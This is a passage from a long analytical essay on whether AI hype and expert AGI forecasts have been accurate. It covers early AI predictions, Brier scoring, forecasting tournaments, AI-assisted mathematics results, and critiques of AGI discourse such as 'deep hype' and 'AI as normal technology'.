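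| Public revision | Yes, in both directions | None in the essay | Some scores changed after publication, but there was no AGI forecast to revise |
| Disclosed interests | The authors argue openly for a pause | Mostly. He says that he works and invests in AI | Obvious from the company's name |
| Headline no stronger than text | No | Yes | The written page makes no claim of AGI, but the slogan was stronger than Brockman's hedges |

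Adding up the rows would be misleading because some features matter more than others. Shumer's essay does best on headlines because its title, "Something Big Is Happening," is too vague to exaggerate anything. A missing definition makes several other features useless, since nobody can assign a probability to an undefined event or say what evidence would count against the prediction. OpenAI's launch has that problem, and Shumer's essay has it to a lesser degree.

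### True warnings and careful mistakes

The nine features measure how well a speaker has supported a claim, not whether it is true. A neighbour who bangs on the door shouting that there is gas in the building has given no definition, no probability and no answer to the opposing case. It is still sensible to leave, because leaving takes little effort, the harm could be enormous, and the neighbour is unlikely to have invented the warning. The nine features include none of these reasons.

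Insiders may be unable to pass the test even when they are right. Someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement can't publish the evidence, and an engineer who has just seen something frightening may not yet have a range of dates. Shumer's essay also does badly in the table, yet its forecast of how long AI could work unaided held up well within months, so anyone who dismissed him for his omissions would have been wrong about that trend.

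The careful forecast in the table, the AI Futures Project's August model, has the opposite problem. It was published with equations, stated inputs and three authors' separate estimates, but events that it had given a very low probability seem to have happened by November. One surprise doesn't prove that the model was bad, because an event with a 4% chance should happen one time in twenty-five. But the authors concluded that it needed changing. Stating the assumptions made the error easier to find, but didn't make it less likely.

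The features also favour people with the time and training to document their reasoning in detail. A nurse who notices that a hospital's new AI system keeps missing the same symptom may have better evidence than a forecaster but present it much less clearly. When someone without those advantages gives a poorly supported warning of serious harm, the useful response is to ask for the missing details, or find someone who can supply them, before deciding that the warning is hype.

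## How accurate have popular claims and expert forecasts been?

The early years of AI largely fit a common account of its history, in which scientists have promised thinking machines every decade since the 1950s and never delivered. But several of the quotations people cite as proof have changed in the retelling, so the original words are worth checking.

### Early predictions in their original words

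In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a simple network of artificial neurons designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, an IBM computer simulating the perceptron learned to tell left from right after about fifty attempts.

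Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* attributes to Rosenblatt the claim that engineers could make brains able to copy themselves on an assembly line. In the Times report, Rosenblatt said this would be possible "in principle". With that qualifier, which the magazine left out, his remark is about what is physically possible and isn't a forecast.

In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) blamed reporters for the fuss over the perceptron. He compared the popular press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and complained about an Oklahoma headline that called the perceptron a Frankenstein monster. He wrote that the perceptron was mainly a model of the brain. But in the summer of 1958, he had told readers of his laboratory's own magazine that they were about to witness the birth of a machine able to perceive and identify its surroundings "without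 any human training or control" (Rosenblatt, 1958).

The results in that article were much more modest. Rosenblatt calculated that a small perceptron trained on 100 squares and 100 circles would classify a new square or circle correctly 85% of the time. He also admitted that this version ended up giving the same response to every input when nobody told it the right answers. The reporters had exaggerated a claim that Rosenblatt himself had already inflated.

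Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, is probably the most quoted of the early optimists. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long passages from a 1957 speech Simon wrote with his colleague Allen Newell. In it, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics admired. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

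The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. In 1996, a program had proved the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra, though people can argue about how important that theorem was. Simon made his ten-year forecast even though he had warned his audience that successful programs of the kind he was describing were "still very few".

In his most famous sentence, Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The sentence is usually dated to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as operating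 earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face.

The context softens Simon's forecast less than Muehlhauser suggests. Under comparative advantage, a person might keep a job that a machine could do because the machine is worth more doing something else. Simon's employment forecast was therefore moderate, but his technical forecast was as bold as it sounds and turned out to be wrong.

The best-known quotation on this subject may not be real. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for Life magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting, in three to eight years, a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called it "made up".

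Muehlhauser found many reasons to distrust Darrach's article. It misspells the name of its subject, the robot Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach also imagines Shakey roaming the moon for months, although the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, one of Shakey's builders, said his team never demonstrated anything for Darrach, although the article opens with Darrach hurrying down a corridor after the robot.

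Minsky's critics can cite his 1967 book instead of the disputed quotation. In it, he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Some careful forecasters were wrong too. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. His guess assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. Even with that condition, the range was far too narrow. By 1970 he had moved his estimate for a machine smarter than any person to about 1994, give or take ten years.

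Other experts were more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 42% thought it would take more than fifty.

At a panel in 1961, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, tried to win over John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who had opened by saying that he was no expert on computers. Pierce remained unconvinced, and answered Minsky's optimistic bets by asking "how long do we have to wait?" His skepticism proved more accurate than McCarthy and Minsky's optimism. People remember Simon and Minsky partly because bold predictions are quotable, so a history based on quotations makes the whole field look more wrong than it was.

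### A famous comparison and a misread spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. They reported that experts contradicted each other, and that their dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from old predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often predicted that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The paper found no support for the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

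That result came from a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) points out that the database had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, and counted the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as the experts. They accept the correction. If the result had been right, a non-expert would have had no reason to prefer an AI researcher's date to a journalist's.

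That label covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. AI researchers who offered an argument or a model were counted among the 33 "non-experts". Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups, so it's not surprising that the groups looked alike.

Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them.

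| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and small differences in the table mean little. But AGI researchers and futurists gave similar dates, and both groups gave dates 10 to 25 years away far more often than other AI researchers did. This would be expected if people who think AGI is close are more likely to make it their subject. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guessed that this selection effect makes a group's median date around two decades earlier. It guessed that dates shift earlier by less than another decade because people are more likely to volunteer and publish early dates than late ones.

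The recount shows what each group expected but not which was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future.

### How the Brier score works

A bare date can only turn out right or wrong. Forecasters who state probabilities can receive a finer grade, and the usual one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, take the probability *p* that the forecaster gave and subtract the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Then square the difference. The score for *N* forecasts is the average:

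Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose companies have promised five AI products for next year. A confident forecaster gives each one a 95% chance of arriving on time, and a cautious forecaster gives each one 70%. Four arrive on time. For each of those, the confident forecaster scores (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 and the cautious one scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09. For the product that doesn't, they score 0.95² = 0.9025 and 0.70² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, so the cautious forecaster does slightly better overall, with an average of 0.17 against 0.1825.

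| Products that arrive | Confident forecaster (95%) | Cautious forecaster (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.1825 | 0.17 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.3625 | 0.25 |

Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the confident forecaster's one failure adds as much to the total as 361 successes. But caution doesn't guarantee a good score. The cautious forecaster does much worse if everything arrives, and with three arrivals does no better than someone who says 50% every time.

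The score also depends heavily on the questions. Anyone can get close to zero by giving a 1% chance to a hundred absurd events. So comparing two forecasters' scores is fair only if they answered the same questions.

### What the 2022 tournament got right and wrong

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament met that condition. Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT's launch, it brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to what happened in AI.

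| What AI achieved | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

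The specialists and the superforecasters both underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Scored as a single yes-or-no event, the Olympiad result would give the specialists a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score. One unlikely event doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, but four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence. The four errors aren't independent, though, because all four results depended on how fast language models improved. The participants may have made one large mistake that affected all four forecasts.

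The climate questions suggest that specialists do not forecast their own field more accurately than superforecasters do. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes a year and the specialists 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

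The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate.

Educated members of the public did far worse. A typical one would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. This is the clearest evidence that ordinary people's unaided guesses deserve less weight than those of either kind of expert, though the forecasts covered a mix of subjects, not just AI.

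Yet the individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Tetlock's political experts also failed to beat extrapolation. The formulas had some advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it did not outperform the trend formula either.

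The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views about human extinction to trust. They found practically no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so short-term accuracy can't yet settle disagreements about risks by 2100. One question still open is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

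### Forecasts that events overtook

LEAP's forecasts are more recent. Participants made them after ChatGPT's release had alerted people to how fast AI could advance, yet several have already proved too slow. METR's time-horizon result from May 2026 was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was within 20 minutes of the experts' median.

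The error was larger on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days. In 2025 the median expert on the panel expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Murphy and colleagues reported that only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. AI reached 94% in September 2026.

That last figure comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who also sits on the LEAP panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. In his view, only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and their overestimates were slight.

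Revenue, like benchmark performance, grew faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario many people had dismissed as absurdly fast, projected annual revenue of only $38 billion for its largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

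In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and readers accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks he underestimated the pace of progress. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, and AI passed that score a year early. One reason he gives is that progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, which then continued.

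He chose which forecasts to include, and since he expects AGI fairly soon, he probably likes finding that others were too sceptical. But the panels recorded their numbers in advance and anyone can check them, so this possible bias is a minor worry for most of his comparisons.

Todd judges company leaders more generously. He says that people would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take between six and 18. At the upper end of that range, the work would take three times as long as promised, which would make the original estimate more than a little optimistic.

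### A scorecard with the opposite result

A different record gives the impression that AI forecasts usually fail. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what the site calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". Its issue of 4 September 2026 listed eleven, of which five had been due long enough to grade. One had come true, the prediction that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

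Four predictions failed. One was Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists, and the other three were about 2025. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code that year, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce during the year.

The two records conflict less than their titles suggest. Amodei, Musk and Altman all run AI companies, and Todd also found that company leaders promised too much too soon. The Ledger contains very little besides predictions from such leaders. Predictions get attention when they give early dates, whereas a panel that wrongly expects a score of 32% on a mathematics benchmark makes no headlines.

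A list of this kind also captures almost no underestimates. Nearly every claim in it has the form "AI will do this by that date", which can be wrong only if the date is too early. If Todd had announced that AI would score at least 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, his claim would have counted as a success in the Ledger, even though he badly underestimated the pace of progress.

Exact deadlines account for more of the difference. If a company leader promises a product for 2025 and it arrives in the summer of 2026, the Ledger counts that as a failure and Todd counts it as a slight delay. Both are reasonable, because an investor who had to repay a loan in December 2025 would care about the date, while a student choosing a career would care much more that the product arrived at all.

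Turning a loose remark into a gradable claim can also change its meaning. Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year, which could hardly turn out false. The Ledger's one success has the reverse problem, because grading it as a success may overstate the original forecast. It records a bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI. According to the terms Christiano published in 2022, he gave the Olympiad result an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Yudkowsky deserves credit for being less surprised, but a forecast of exactly 16% would have had a Brier score of 0.71, much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

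Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows how much a claim about what AI can do may differ from a claim about what people do with it. In 2016 Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten, but people rarely quote that part. The Ledger grades the forecast by employment, and the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

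This is a fair test of Hinton's advice, which would have left hospitals short of doctors, but not of whether software could read scans better than a radiologist. A hospital with such software might still need people to examine patients, talk to surgeons and take legal responsibility. An article listed on AI Forecast Ledger's news page, *The Wire* (2026), reports that AI has changed radiologists' work a good deal without replacing them.

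Forecasters have underestimated adoption as well as capability. Revenue was higher than expected, and AI assisted with about 5.7% of work at the end of 2025, when most of the LEAP panel had expected 4%. But the replacement of people has lagged behind the loud predictions. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on total employment or economic output by now.

Even that may be changing slightly. *The Wire* also lists a Stanford study that found employment of young workers had fallen 19% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. Such an effect would be slow to appear in headcounts for an established profession such as radiology.

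### From a literature search to the Riemann hypothesis

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science work, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand such problems, some easy to state but very hard to solve, and solving ten at once would have been a historic result.

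Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that catalogues the problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, which didn't mean that none existed. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found published solutions to the ten problems. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post.

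The researchers who ran the search had correctly written that the problems were "listed as open". Weil's version changed three words and presented the literature search as a mathematical breakthrough. The search was useful because a proof forgotten in an obscure journal helps few people. But Weil's post was hype, since it claimed far more than the evidence supported.

Within a year of Weil's claim that AI had solved open math problems, it was doing so. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved an Erdős problem more or less by themselves, and that nobody could find an earlier solution. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, according to Todd.

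On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how much the number of primes below any given point can differ from a simple estimate. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this second result would have been huge news on any other Friday.

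Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean rather than as an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check that every step of a proof follows from the ones before. Yates (2026) explained that day in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that this is a much stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof with several checkers.

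A headline can mislead even when the theorem it reports has been proved. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credited AI in its title, while Williams credited the mathematician. According to Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

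The LEAP panel had avoided this difficulty by asking about AI that solves "or substantially assists in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. In 2025 the median expert gave this a 60% chance of happening by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it above 81% and another quarter below 30%. Scored as a yes-or-no forecast, 60% gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but that score ignores the date. The event happened in the first year, and a 60% chance spread evenly over fifteen years is only 4% a year.

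Other forecasts were less accurate. Todd reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. He himself gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and having a new idea.

Even given the results of 2026, Weil's post was wrong and Bloom's correction was right. People had already solved those ten problems, and in October 2025 Weil had no evidence that GPT-5 could have solved them without that earlier work. But the episode was also not evidence that AI would take decades to produce important new mathematics.

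Gary Marcus made that kind of mistake about a different forecast. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict such rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt turned out to be right, though the following year's proofs don't show whether he had good reasons for his prediction when he made it. Marcus's dismissal is easier to judge, because he ruled out a possibility that even the sceptical quarter of the LEAP panel had not.

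## Is expert speculation about AGI itself hype?

Benjamin Todd and the AI Forecast Ledger grade AGI forecasts against events, which assumes that a careful forecast differs in kind from a slogan. Some critics reject this assumption and think that a forecaster who gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 is promoting the same idea as an executive who announces its arrival. They think the forecaster may do more harm because serious people listen.

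### A vague word that attracts money

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender, both prominent critics of the AI industry, call AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit whoever is trying to build it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition", while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set the threshold at $100 billion in profit. Anyone could check whether a company had met that threshold, but the company could do so with a product that nobody would call intelligent.

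Hanna and Bender's main concern is that belief in AGI lets people leave present political problems to a future machine, which excuses those who would otherwise have to deal with them. For example, Eric Schmidt has said that we needn't worry about the emissions from AI systems because AGI will solve climate change, and Demis Hassabis has suggested that AI could help end all disease within five to ten years. Hanna and Bender make the same complaint about warnings of extinction, which they consider another version of belief in a robot god.

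The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, wrote in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments". If a machine will eventually solve everything, building it takes priority over other uses of money. Governments can also treat the race as unstoppable and leave the companies alone. And if people believe that more computing power will produce AGI, investment flows to the few companies that already have the most chips. AI Now adds that AI specialists are treated as authorities on medicine or education, while nurses and parents have to fight for a say in how the systems are used.

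AI Now exaggerates too. It says companies "constantly assert" that AGI is weeks or months away, but the two documents it cites, a blog post by Sam Altman and a Microsoft paper on GPT-4, give no such date. AI Now's argument about power doesn't depend on this exaggeration. If AGI arrived in 2030 and three companies owned it, the argument would be stronger than it is now, even though the forecasts of AGI would have been right.

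### Warnings that advertise

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims about its product but responds with dread instead of wonder. Belshaw connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint about the "mind-control ray" that Zuckerberg keeps trying to sell to investors, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Critics who warn that Meta can control minds support this sales pitch, and are much more welcome than those who ask whether the advertisements work at all.

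Vice's *Cyber: Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, applied the idea to AI. AI Now similarly argues that warnings about human extinction make flawed systems look all-powerful, encourage more people to use them, and feed the belief that America must build them before China does.

Criti-hype is a useful idea, but it applies only where the account of the product is inflated. If a drug company says its new painkiller is fifty times as strong as morphine, a doctor who warns of overdoses has accepted the company's figure. The warning is criti-hype only if the company has exaggerated the drug's strength, and studying the doctor's rhetoric can't establish that.

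### Deep hype

Ordinary hype tends to fade once the product comes out and disappoints people. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to explain why hype about AGI has lasted. He defines deep hype as long-term overpromising in which people promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so almost nobody can check the promise now.

In his account, uncertainty keeps the process going. Nobody agrees on what AGI is, what it will be for, when it will come or how it will make money. Its effects on government, the economy, world politics, human survival and ethics are just as uncertain. Promoters fill these gaps with what he calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined things that people with scientific authority present almost as facts. Venture capitalists, who make money from a few enormous successes, fund the most ambitious stories. The funding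 makes the stories more believable, which attracts more funding.

The theory builds on the sociology of expectations, a field that studies how predictions affect events as well as whether they come true. Moore's law is a standard example. Once chip makers expected the number of transistors on a chip to double every two years, each had to plan for it or fall behind, and their plans helped to make it happen. Harro van Lente, one of the field's founders, and his colleagues found that people hold more varied expectations of technologies with vague uses than of narrow ones. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that this variety helps a technology survive disappointment, since its promoters can switch to another promise. Promoters of a narrow product such as insulin can't do this. The sociologist Jens Beckert argued in *Imagined Futures* (2016) that investors who can't calculate the odds rely on "fictional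 expectations", plausible stories that they treat as if they were true.

The term "deep hype" describes some claims about AGI very well. In September 2024, Altman wrote of reaching superintelligence in "a few thousand days". If "a few" means two to five, the date is between early 2030 and mid-2038. The phrase sounds exact because it is given in days, but it covers a range of eight years and comes with no definition of superintelligence.

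The theory explains AGI forecasts in general less well. Belsunces Gonçalves compares AGI to nuclear fusion, as something always just out of reach, but many forecasts of AGI have moved closer over the years, including those in the AI Impacts surveys. He could reply that urgency is also part of deep hype, since he says promoters present AGI as both near and distant. But then the theory would be supported whether the forecast dates moved closer or receded, and it is hard to see what could count against it.

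He also says early in the paper that the feasibility of AGI is disputed, but later treats AGI as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". His evidence consists of statements he selected from AGI's promoters and a few prominent people worried about it, and he doesn't compare AGI with technologies whose distant promises came true. In one example, he places the open letter calling for a pause in AI development six days after a Senate hearing in May 2023, but the letter came out in March.

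### Four separate charges

These critics say that speculation about AGI is false, untestable, self-interested and a distraction from present harms. People often treat these four criticisms as one, but one can easily apply to a claim when the others don't. For example, a company that correctly says its vaccine works is making a claim that is both self-interested and true. Each criticism also needs its own kind of evidence.

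| Charge | What would support it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| False | Progress stalls, or deadlines pass | AI does things that critics said it couldn't |
| Untestable | Claims lack definitions, dates or odds | Forecasters make predictions specific enough to fail |
| Self-interested | People who stand to gain make bolder claims than equally informed people who don't | People make similar claims when they gain nothing, or lose by speaking |
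| Distracting | Present harms get less attention or money as talk of AGI grows | Concern about both grows together |

Expert speculation about AGI is not itself hype. Hanna and Bender wrote in 2025 that chatbots are proficient at "one thing", predicting words from other words, and mocked the idea that they could do science autonomously. AI Now cited scholars who hold that AI can reflect, compress or remix what people have made but cannot create. Both descriptions have held up poorly, most obviously because of Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof by 99.6%, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*. If the proof is a remix of existing mathematics, then remixing can settle one of the field's hardest questions. Alpöge steered the work, so it was not science without people, but it went far beyond what Hanna and Bender's description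 would suggest.

AI Now also dismissed FrontierMath as a narrow test of closed-ended questions and a poor guide to the grand promises. It was a better guide than that in mathematics, where very high scores and important new theorems came within months of each other. The objection is still sound for medicine and climate change, where answering a set question well is only a small part of the work. The five to ten years Hassabis gave for ending disease have not yet passed. Critics who based their case on what language models could never do now need a different argument, but the mathematical results don't affect criticism based on who owns the models.

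The charge that AGI forecasts are untestable fits Altman's "few thousand days" and Greg Brockman's "AGI era", but not the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts were specific enough for strangers to find the errors, or the panels that predicted AI's scores on FrontierMath and got them badly wrong. Some claims fall in between. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes a 2011 estimate by Shane Legg of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. We can soon check whether AGI arrived by then, but a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score either way, so the result will be little evidence of Legg's foresight.

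**Self-interested.** Altman and Jensen Huang stand to gain, but many people who take AGI seriously have no AI company to promote. In September 2026, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, signed an open letter, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) reports that they expressed "extreme concern" about what the pace of AI means for humanity, and that almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day. Most mathematicians lose status if machines become better at mathematics, and they gain nothing obvious by saying so. Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares when he resigned, but kept his stake in OpenAI. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel, who have no AI products to sell, also think AGI will probably arrive this century.

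These cases are difficult to explain as marketing, but that doesn't make the forecasts right. The mathematicians may know little about AI outside their own field, and superforecasters may have picked up the industry's assumptions from the news.

Anthropic is a harder case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, quotes the company's filing for its stock offering, which warns that dramatically accelerated progress from AI, as the company defines it, "may imminently" occur. Investors could read this as a danger or as a reason to buy the stock. Companies can face lawsuits for misleading statements in such filings, so the warning is better evidence than a slogan at a press briefing, but the company also has a clear financial motive.

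Critics have interests too. Hanna and Bender recommend their own book, *The AI Con*, in their article, but that is not a reason to reject their arguments.

AI Now gives examples of AGI speculation distracting people from immediate harms, but no measurements. The most direct test is a set of experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025, in which about 10,800 people read different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, which had worried them more than catastrophe to begin with.

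This is good evidence about public concern but not about governments, because a committee that spends a day on one bill can't spend it on another. Hanna and Bender argue that promises of AGI helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in 2025. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, so even if promises of AGI helped to motivate it, they were not enough to make it law. A proper test would compare the number of hearings, laws and research grants on present harms before and after talk of AGI became widespread.

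### AI as normal technology

Someone can reject predictions of imminent superintelligence and still speculate carefully about AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, did this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their sense of "normal" includes technologies that changed the world, such as electricity and the internet. They argue against seeing AI as something like a separate species that acts for itself.

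Their forecast depends on how new technologies spread. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, explains their three stages with an example from law. Making a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Invention can be sudden, and a model can improve enormously in a month, but diffusion is slow because people have to change their habits, contracts and rules.

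Software is a demanding test of this view because AI is most capable at coding and few regulations slow its adoption there. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that there is now enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it passes some level of ability. They compare a programmer's job to a sandwich, with writing code in the middle, between deciding what to build and delivering it to users and taking responsibility for it. AI has taken over much of the writing, but they don't expect better models alone to automate the rest.

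Their essay covers total demand for programmers, and they promised a sequel on why individual careers could still be rocky. Their argument is therefore compatible with the Stanford finding that employment has fallen among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more explicit about the limits of their thesis. In their 2025 guide to the essay, they acknowledged that a worldview like theirs can seem tautological to the people who hold it. They were also puzzled that so many readers came to agree with them after being disappointed by GPT-5, since one product update is weak evidence about the future of AI. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) wrote that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps designing better successors.

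That September, in response to Anthropic's chart of how much of its work it had handed to AI, Narayanan set out what he thought lay between current AI and such a break. He pointed out that delegating a task isn't the same as automating it, that automating tasks isn't automating the whole process, and that an automated process might not produce faster progress. He added that faster progress isn't recursive self-improvement, and that recursive self-improvement might not lead to an intelligence explosion. He expects people to keep the work that is hard to specify as a task, and he welcomes this because it keeps them in control. He thinks AI improving itself with no people involved could end that control, and that regulators should focus on this possibility.

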